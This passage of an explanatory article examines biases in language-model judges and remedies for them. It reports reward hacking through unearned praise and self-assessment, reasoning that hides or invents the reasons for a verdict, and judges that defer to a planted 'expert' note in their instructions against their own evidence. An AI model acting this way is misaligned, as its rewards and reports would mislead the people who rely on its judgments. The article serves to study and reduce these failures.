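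A judge told that "accuracy matters most" may apply quite different weights when it writes its own verdict. Weights such as 0.7 for accuracy therefore have a reliable effect only if a program computes the total from the judge's scores.

### When the rubric score becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubric scores as training rewards, as Gunjal and colleagues did in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The model then learns to produce whatever the judge over-rewards, so those features become more common in its answers as training continues, whereas using a judge only for evaluation leaves the answers unchanged.

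*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that unearned praise and favourable self-assessment gained reward. Neither makes an answer better, but a judge could count the praise towards a criterion about tone, and might give an answer a point for completeness because it calls itself thorough.

Feuer and colleagues call a similar result "stylistic reward hacking". The 8-billion-parameter model in their tests ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and they describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. Its developers had trained it on preferences between answers, not on rubric scores, so the result is only analogous.

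They also compared the rankings of eight leading models on several benchmarks. Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, but only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. With only eight models, though, the true value of that second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM, so a training reward that closely follows human preferences would also miss some of the substance.

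Sunkavalli's judges differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, which would make a pass mark unreliable. But some training methods compare several answers to the same question, and a judge that marks them all down by the same amount does no harm. A preference for polish can still distort the comparison, because some answers are more polished than others.

With equal weights in the invented example, adding two points of fluency raises the faulty answer's score by 0.5, as much as correcting the error would. If fluency is easier for a model to improve than accuracy, the model can gain the same score more easily by improving fluency. Giving accuracy a weight of 0.7 cuts the direct reward for fluency to 0.2 and raises the reward for correcting the error to 1.4.

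But suppose polish also inflates the accuracy score by one point. Polishing the faulty answer then adds 0.75 to its total score with equal weights (0.5 from fluency and 0.25 from apparent accuracy) and 0.9 with the heavier weight on accuracy (0.2 and 0.7). Weighting accuracy heavily lets the correct answer win the comparison, but it also increases the reward for looking accurate. A developer could test which effect is stronger by training the same model under both sets of weights and having people count the factual errors during training.

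## Do the judge's written reasons show when a cue decided?

A developer who suspects that polish has inflated an accuracy score may check the judge's written reasons. A filled-in rubric has a score for each criterion and often a sentence explaining it, but it can serve as an audit trail only if those explanations include what changed the verdict. If an expert label raised the accuracy score but the explanation mentions only the answer's "careful explanation", a reviewer learns nothing about the label's effect and may trust the verdict more than a bare number.

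The marks themselves may not depend much on the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used one criterion for each of 500 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with grading criteria. When the researchers rewrote each response to reverse it, the judge reversed its verdict on the criterion in only 37.7% of 493 usable pairs. Some rewrites may not have changed the part of the response that the criterion covered, but this would have to be very common to account for the other 62%.

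### Labels that changed verdicts and labels that appeared in the reasons

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and colleagues extended their 2025 experiment from two judges to six: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. Each judge compared 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Each text had a label giving its source, its date (1950 or 2025), or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The judge gave its choice and a brief reason, and saw each pair again with the labels swapped. The team calculated the share of reasons that mentioned the label, which they call the *cue acknowledgment rate*.

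| Judge | Label and task | Net shift in choices | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date, factual | 30 points to the newer text | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, factual | 32 points to the newer text | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, creative | 29 points to the newer text | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, creative | 71 points to the newer text | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Source, creative | 45 points to the human over the language model | 1.5% |
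| Qwen3-235B | Education, creative | 74 points to the educated author | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Age, creative | 29 points to the older author | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity, factual | 3 points to the White author | 46% |

Date labels shifted GPT-4o's and Qwen's judgments about equally on the factual questions, though GPT-4o's reasons never mentioned the labels and more than half of Qwen's did. Mentioning a cue therefore doesn't remove its effect. It might still reduce the effect, since nobody knows how far Qwen's judgments would have shifted if its reasons hadn't mentioned the dates.

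On the stories, Qwen's judgments shifted almost as much, but it mentioned the date in only 5% of its reasons. This may be because a recent date is a defensible reason to prefer a factual answer, which can become outdated, but an odd reason to prefer a story.

The prompt may also have shaped the reasons. It told the judges to consider "correctness and clarity", and in Marioriyad and colleagues' 2025 paper, the judges cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness and never mentioned a label. A rubric gives judges even more terms like these to cite. But neither experiment tested a prompt without criteria, so we can't tell whether naming criteria makes a judge less likely to mention the cue.

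Judges never acknowledged source labels more than 2% of the time. Marioriyad and colleagues report that judges prefer experts to humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources, but the evidence for this ranking is uneven. All six judges preferred the human label to the language-model label on the stories, by 7 to 45 points. The team tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on factual questions, and only against an unknown source. It produced a shift of 18 points, compared with 7 for the human label. The team compared the language-model label with an unknown source for only two judges, and the shifts were 2 to 4 points. If four verdicts changed, they would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

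Gender labels produced small shifts in both directions, and the written reasons never mentioned them. This is not a fault, because a judge that ignores a label has no reason to mention it. The 2025 paper, however, describes a faithful judge as one that rarely shifts and often acknowledges the cue.

The ethnicity result is harder to interpret because Qwen often mentioned the label, yet its choices showed little net shift. The label may have had no effect, or it may have moved verdicts in both directions, for example 20 towards the Black author and 23 towards the White author. Either way, a developer who searched the reasons for label words would flag Qwen's verdicts here but not GPT-4o's verdicts on dated answers.

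The high rates all come from Gemma and Qwen. Llama 3 is also an open model, but its written reasons never mentioned the date on either task. This weakens the paper's other suggestion, that open models are more transparent than closed ones.

### Mentions in the wrong place

The acknowledgment rate covers all of a judge's reasons, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. Qwen gave 200 reasons for the dated factual answers, two for each pair, and about 114 of them (57%) mentioned the date. A net shift of 32 points means that the date changed the verdict in at least 32 pairs. If it was exactly 32, all 64 reasons for those pairs could be among the 86 or so that didn't mention the date. Qwen may therefore never have mentioned the date when it changed the verdict. GPT-4o's rate was zero, so it never mentioned the label, whether or not the label changed the verdict.

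The judges also gave only a brief justification, which the output format placed after the choice. Both papers treat this justification as a form of chain of thought, but it is closer to an explanation after the fact and shows little about what a judge would write if it reasoned first.

### Is reasoning written before the answer more revealing?

Two years after Turpin's team raised this problem, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer, which is a better denominator than all cases. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of candour. Models that learned to exploit hints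 through reinforcement learning acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, rather than just mentioning it. By this standard, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

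DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the study by Chen's team, so these results don't show that newer models are more open. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. His other classifier, which accepted any matching phrase and sent the remaining cases to three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

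The two classifiers disagreed most about the hint closest to an expert label, a Stanford professor's opinion. Phrase matching counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged, while Claude counted 53.9%. So in at least 43% of cases, the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor's opinion but, according to Claude's classification, didn't base the answer on it. Some of that gap will be classifier error, but a model can mention an authority, change its answer to match, and present that answer as its own.

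Developers often keep only the final output, which may omit some of what was in the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young separately searched the thinking and the final answers from the same experiment for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | All hints | Professor's hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% | 58.8% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% | 38.7% |
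| Answer only | 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Neither | 11.8% | 2.4% |

The 55.4% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and in most of the strongest cases the visible answer was a single letter with no reasons. That answer doesn't disclose the hint, but it doesn't give a false account of the choice either. A judge that has to fill in a rubric has to write more than a letter, and what it writes may be more misleading.

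These experiments concern exam questions, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that resemble judging. Seven models screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. The team changed one feature at a time and looked for features that shifted decisions but that the model cited in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. One such feature was formal writing, which raised loan approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two Gemma 3 models.

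The team also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with its ordinary counterpart Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the loan task. Both had the same number of uncited influences, and the team set aside almost the same share of features because the model cited them (97.0% and 97.2%). For this pair, training to reason didn't make the stated reasons more complete.

### Omitting the cue, translating it, or discounting it

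A judge may prefer an answer because of a cue, such as an expert label, without its written reasons showing this. This can happen in several ways, and each needs a different check.

**The reason omits the label.** The judge writes that the answer "covers the main causes", which may be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. This is a fair point about reasoning that comes before an answer, because a hint may prompt a model to look for arguments on one side, and those arguments may then lead it to the answer. But a reviewer still needs to know why the model looked for arguments on that side. The paper's point also doesn't apply to a judge that wrote its verdict first, because a reason written afterwards can't have led to the verdict.

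**The judge restates the label as a criterion.** It writes, for example, that the answer is "more precise". Tapwal and colleagues designed their padding and tone tests with this in mind, expecting judges to call length "detail" and certainty "precision". They found that explanations changed even when verdicts didn't. Arcuschin's team found a clear case when Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one, calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern, but approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

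A model can also invent a justification in its visible answer. In one of Young's examples, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported the right answer to a question about diabetic patients with catheters, but its visible answer justified the hinted option with a mechanism involving diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking.

**The reason names the label and discounts it.** The judge writes that one answer comes from an expert but that it has considered only the content. This is the most reassuring of the three and the hardest to assess, because a judge that really ignored the label could write the same sentence. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), some models trained to imitate examples of independent reasoning declared that they should not let popular opinion influence them, then gave the wrong answer without doing any analysis. The paper calls this "performative independence", but illustrates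 it with a handful of case studies and doesn't count how often it occurs. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than other models did, sometimes calling them irrelevant to the loan. Their method counts such a disclaimer as citing the feature, so it would not list a discounted cue as a hidden influence even if the cue had changed the decision.

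### What the text can show and what needs a rerun

A reviewer who has only the filled-in rubric can still check a good deal.

| Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Does the reason mention the cue? | The reason |
| Is the praise true of the answer? | The reason and the answer |
| Do the scores add up to the verdict? | The scores and weights |
| Did the cue change the verdict? | Repeated runs with and without the cue |
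| Which criterion did the cue inflate? | The scores from those runs |

Checking the judge's praise against the answer can show when the judge has presented a cue as a merit. If the judge calls an answer more precise but it contains no more specific claims than its rival, the judge probably favored it for another reason. Accurate praise doesn't rule out a cue's influence, though, since both answers may deserve it. A judge's mention of the cue is also inconclusive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which scores acknowledgment in solutions to school mathematics problems, warns that a high score doesn't mean the written reasoning caused the answer or that the model would resist the bias if the prompt changed.

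A rerun without the cue can answer that last question, as long as the developer also repeats the unaltered run to measure ordinary randomness.

Unlike a bare verdict, rubric scores can reveal an influence too small to change the winner. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5, and completeness and clarity have 0.25 each. With an expert label, an answer scores 4 on all three, for a total of 4.0. Without the label, its accuracy score falls to 3 and its total to 3.5. With or without the label, the answer beats a rival that scores 3.2, so a developer who compared only verdicts would conclude that the label had no effect. But if the rival scores 3.7, the answer wins only with the label. The judge could write "well supported" beside the accuracy score in every run, so its written reasons might not show the label's influence.

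## Which procedures reduce the effect of cues, and what do they cost?

Once a rerun shows that a cue changes a judge's verdicts, a developer can warn the judge about the cue, have the judge or another model review the verdict, or delete the cue before the judge sees it. Because a cue sometimes leads a judge to correct a mistake, all three remedies can stop helpful flips (wrong to right) as well as harmful ones (right to wrong).

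### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, counted both kinds. Their judges graded AI agents on tasks such as fixing a bug or moving data into a database. The judges could run code, query the database and open the agent's files before deciding whether the agent had done its task. The roughly 980 items came from five datasets: SWE-Bench-Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and three parts of AJ-Bench (files, databases and web research). Automatic checks supplied the correct verdict for each item.

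Each judge first graded an item three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. The team then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and determined with confidence that it met all the requirements or that it left some unmet, whichever contradicted the judge's verdict. The judge then graded the item three more times.

| Judge | Right without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Right with the note |
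|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

According to the paper's summary, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which is close to Opus's overall rate. The rate was higher on some individual datasets, such as the database tasks, where the note overturned 36 of Qwen's 47 correct verdicts. Opus went from being the most accurate judge without the note to the least accurate with it. Sonnet's accuracy barely changed, because about as many of its verdicts changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

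Some of these flips would have happened without the note, because the judges' output was partly random. The team doesn't describe a second set of gradings without the note, so we don't know how many. Sonnet flipped only 3% of its correct verdicts on SWE-Bench-Verified, so random flips were rare there. They could be more common among verdicts that a judge first got wrong, since those may have been closer calls.

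The Claude judges had usually found the evidence they needed. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the records and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran similar queries and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and marked the work as a failure.

Brown and colleagues call this *over-trust*. They had three models compare each flipped run with one without the note, and the models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's as over-trust. (The paper gives Opus's version as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) In the remaining flips, the judge invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. Three people independently labeled 97 harmful flips from all the judges and also found that over-trust was the most common category, at 73%.

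Both Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they investigated longer, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The two open models flipped less often in longer runs. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to investigate more won't fix the problem, but the experiment didn't control the length of the runs, so longer investigation may not have caused the flips. A judge whose evidence contradicts an expert may take extra steps to reconcile the two, as the judge of the database did. Harder tasks may also cause both longer runs and more doubt.

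The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of error a failed piece of work contained. After reading a note that stated that the errors were present, it added 46% to 65% of the kinds it had left unmarked. When the note instead asked it to check for the errors, it added only 22% to 24%. A developer who has to pass on a reviewer's suspicion can therefore reduce its influence considerably by phrasing it as a request to check.

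### What four remedies saved and lost

The team tried four remedies with Sonnet 4.6:

- A one-line *warning* said that any earlier review might be unreliable, and told the judge to decide from the evidence without deferring to it.
- A *checklist* made the judge work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each. It could pass the work only if every requirement had such evidence.
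- A *learned skill* gave the judge a page of advice, which the team had drawn from the judge's past runs.
- An *audit* took a second look at each "fail" verdict and overturned it if it cited no specific failure.

To compare them, suppose a judge is right on a share a of 100 items, and every note contradicts its first verdict. If h is the harmful flip rate and g the helpful one, the notes change its number of right verdicts by

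100 × [(1 − a)g − ah].

Without a remedy, a judge that is right on 80 of 100 items gains 20 × 0.30 = 6 correct verdicts and loses 80 × 0.18 = 14.4, a net loss of 8.4.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change for a judge right on 80 of 100 | Beats no remedy when accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −8.4 | |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −1.6 | 58% |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | −9.0 | 85% |
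| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | −3.8 | 63% |
| Audit | 16% | 29% | −7.0 | 33% |

The checklist, which is the remedy most like the structured reasoning developers often recommend, makes this judge slightly less accurate than no remedy. It prevents 1.6 harmful flips but also 2.2 helpful ones. It would break even at an accuracy, a, of about 85%, where 2a = 11(1 − a), but Sonnet's accuracy without the note was only about 75%. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 77% to 92%. The checklist may help so little because the judge often has the evidence already and defers to the note anyway.

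Some of the helpful flips were worth keeping. Across all four judges, the models classified 33% of them as cases in which the judge made a check it had skipped without the note. In one example, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the web page with the list was blocked. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but with the note it found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't on the list. In another 29% of helpful flips, the judge just followed a note that happened to be right, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

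The calculation assumes that a remedy doesn't change the judge's accuracy when there is no note. The flip rates can't show whether this is true, and a rule to fail any work that lacks evidence for even one requirement could easily change that accuracy.

The paper also gives two sets of starting rates for Sonnet. Its comparison of remedies has 18% harmful and 30% helpful flips, but its counts for the five datasets have 11% and 33%. With the second pair, our judge would lose about 2 verdicts to the notes instead of 8.4. The team may have tested the remedies on different runs, so the ranking of the remedies is more trustworthy than the size of the losses.

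A larger problem is the assumption that every note opposes the judge. Real reviewers often agree with it, and when they disagree they may be right. Suppose the notes are right on a share q of the items, independently of the judge, and a note that agrees with the judge changes nothing. For the judge that starts with 80 right verdicts, the net change is then

6q − 14.4(1 − q) with no remedy, and 2.4q − 4(1 − q) with the warning.

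The warning is better only when q is below about 0.74. If the reviewers are right 80% of the time, the notes add 1.9 correct verdicts without the warning and 1.1 with it.

Brown's team knew what the cue would be when they wrote the warning, so it would probably work less well against a cue the developer hadn't foreseen. The learned skill has the same advantage. According to an appendix, it was written without naming any specific cue, but it includes an instruction that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence.

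### Can a judge catch its own mistake?

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a warning with a form of self-criticism called *self-debiasing*. They tested three judges on seven kinds of bias, with 500 items for each. The warning described the bias and told the judge not to let it affect the verdict. In self-debiasing, the judge gave a verdict, analysed whether the named bias had influenced it, and then decided again.

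For the authority test, a model added invented citations to wrong answers and made the right ones sound casual or unsure. In the length test, the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one included several lines of working. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Cue | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
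| GPT-OSS-120B | Authority | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Self-debiasing did better than the ordinary prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The warning hardly affected the length results, but against authority bias it worked better than self-debiasing with Claude and Gemma, and about as well with GPT-OSS.

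Claude got 106 authority items wrong with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-debiasing corrected only 28. In the typical failure, Claude's critique identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but attributed the first verdict to the answer's relevance. The critique prompt may be partly responsible, because it limits reports of bias to cases with clear evidence.

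The ordinary prompt also did not allow any explanation, so self-debiasing added written reasoning and a second attempt as well as a search for bias. A variant that asked Claude about "any systematic bias", without naming one, helps separate these effects. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points on length, compared with 4.6 for the version that named the bias, and by 2.0 points on authority, compared with 5.6. Yin and colleagues describe this general version as nearly as effective, which is true for some biases but not for these two. Listing all seven biases in the prompt worked almost as well as naming the right one, so a developer needn't know which cue to expect.

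In six of the seven tests, the cue always favoured the wrong answer, as it did in Wang's tests of remedies for reasoning models, so the results can't show whether the judge over-corrects by rejecting a good answer because it carries the cue. Self-debiasing also takes more computation than a warning, since the judge has to write a critique and give a second verdict.

### A separate model that looks for bias

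A developer can also have another model review the judge's verdict, as Yang, Bao and colleagues did in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They trained small reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 explanations, generated by a larger model, of biased and unbiased verdicts. The resulting *reasoning-based bias detector* takes the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, and classifies the verdict as biased or unbiased. If the verdict is classified as biased, the judge receives the detector's reasoning and a prompt to reconsider. This can repeat until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

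The team tested the detector with eight judges from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 8-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by an average of 37.2 points on pairs where the wrong answer was longer, 9.9 points on pairs with a false majority claim, and 8.5 points on questions where the right option had a negative tone.

The largest gain may not come from reduced bias. With the detector, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer in 92.0% of the length pairs, but it was right on both the length version and the original version in only 44.0% of cases. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the original pairs (44% plus the 8% it got wrong in the length version), which is close to guessing. A judge that can hardly tell right from wrong mathematics would not reach 92% just by ignoring length. The detector is itself a reasoning model, so it may have solved the problems and passed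 its conclusions to the judge. That help is useful, but a developer could get it more simply by using a better judge.

The detector did less well on public test sets. On versions of LLMBar and JudgeBench with length and majority cues, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The gains quoted in the paper's text, about 5 to 11 points, come from the 14-billion-parameter version.

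Yin's team later ran the smaller detector with its 2026 judges. The detector lowered their accuracy in five of nine tests on authority, confident tone and formatting, which it hadn't been trained to detect. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, although it had been trained to detect position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the detector adds 1.5 seconds and about $0.0024 per item. That is cheap compared with running a large judge, but not compared with running a small one. Soumik reports that running his merged prompt in both orders costs about $0.001 per pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4.

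### Deleting the cue before the judge reads

Deleting an author's name or an earlier verdict takes almost no effort, and it keeps the judge from deferring to that label even if the judge would have ignored a warning. Human peer review offers some evidence that hiding names changes decisions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions fell when reviewers couldn't see who the authors were. It also notes that reviewers often recognise well-known authors anyway.

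Language models can recognise authors too, including themselves. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five judges compare their own answers about long passages with other models' answers. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. When they replaced two words in that answer with synonyms, the judges recognised and preferred it less often.

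However, hiding the style more thoroughly had the opposite effect. When the judge first paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both were in its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles matched, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. Their main results also don't show whether the synonyms sometimes led the judge to reject its own answer when it was the better one.

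*SGHA* (2026), a system for finding research problems, converts proposals from different methods into the same set of fields and hides the method names before judging, to even out differences in format. It marks missing fields as "not provided" instead of filling them in, so the judge can still see if a proposal has no evaluation plan. However, the pattern of missing fields could reveal which method produced the proposal.

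A full rewrite can change the content. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite research ideas in plain language, and human checkers compared 40 of the rewrites with the originals. The checkers found that two (5%) had lost some substance and three (7.5%) no longer seemed equal in quality. These counts are small, but a developer who rewrites thousands of answers this way should check a sample.

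Rewriting also can't help when style isn't the problem. *RealMath-Eval* rewrote 72 student solutions that a judge had badly misscored, using a standard format and leaving their logic unchanged. The judge still made a large error on 64 of them.

Whether to delete a feature depends on its relevance to the judge's question. An author's name doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests, so a developer can hide it without losing useful information. But hiding a doctor's qualifications can discard evidence, and removing useful headings or a necessary "may" could make a good answer worse.

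Earlier reviews fall between these cases because they contain real information, but the judge tends to rely on it too much. One option is to hide the review, let the judge decide, and send a person the items on which the two disagree. If the judge and the reviewer are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32 of 100 pass-or-fail items. A person then has to decide those 32, and if they do so correctly, the only errors left are the 4 items that both got wrong. More errors will remain if the judge and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

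### A test to run before choosing a prompt

Results for one judge and cue transfer poorly to others, so developers should test their own. The label swap that Marioriyad and colleagues used is a good starting point. The following version adds what the other studies lacked:

1. Collect 100 pairs in which people agree that one answer is better, and 100 pairs with equivalent content. Include difficult pairs, because helpful flips can occur only where the judge is wrong at first.
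2. Have the judge compare each pair twice without the cue. Differences between these two runs give the noise floor.
3. Add the cue to one answer, then move it to the other, and change nothing else. For a cue such as length, write a padded version of each answer and check that the facts are the same.
4. Repeat all four runs with the answers in the opposite order.
5. Do the same with every prompt under consideration, such as a bare verdict, a step-by-step prompt and a rubric. Keep the rule on ties the same, and test any warning as a separate prompt.

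With three prompts, this comes to 200 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4,800 verdicts. At Soumik's prices, they would cost about $2.40 to $36.

| Where the cue is | What to count | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| On the worse answer | Right verdicts that become wrong | Harm from following the cue |
| On the better answer | Wrong verdicts that become right | Help from following the cue |
| On the better answer | Right verdicts that become wrong | Over-correction |
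| On either of two equal answers | Verdicts for each side, and ties | A consistent lean |

The pairs in which one answer is better are essential, because a model can ignore style and still fail to recognize quality. In one setting that Ji and colleagues tested, a model trained to review papers hardly changed its scores when the style changed, but it also never scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one.

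To choose between prompts, the developer can put the flip rates into the formula above, along with an estimate of how often the cue is right in practice. A test on a hundred pairs can detect only large effects. If the judge is right on 80 of them and the cue overturns 10% of those verdicts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. If the cue corrects 30% of the other 20 verdicts, the margin is about 20 points, so choosing between prompts with similar results requires several times as many difficult pairs.
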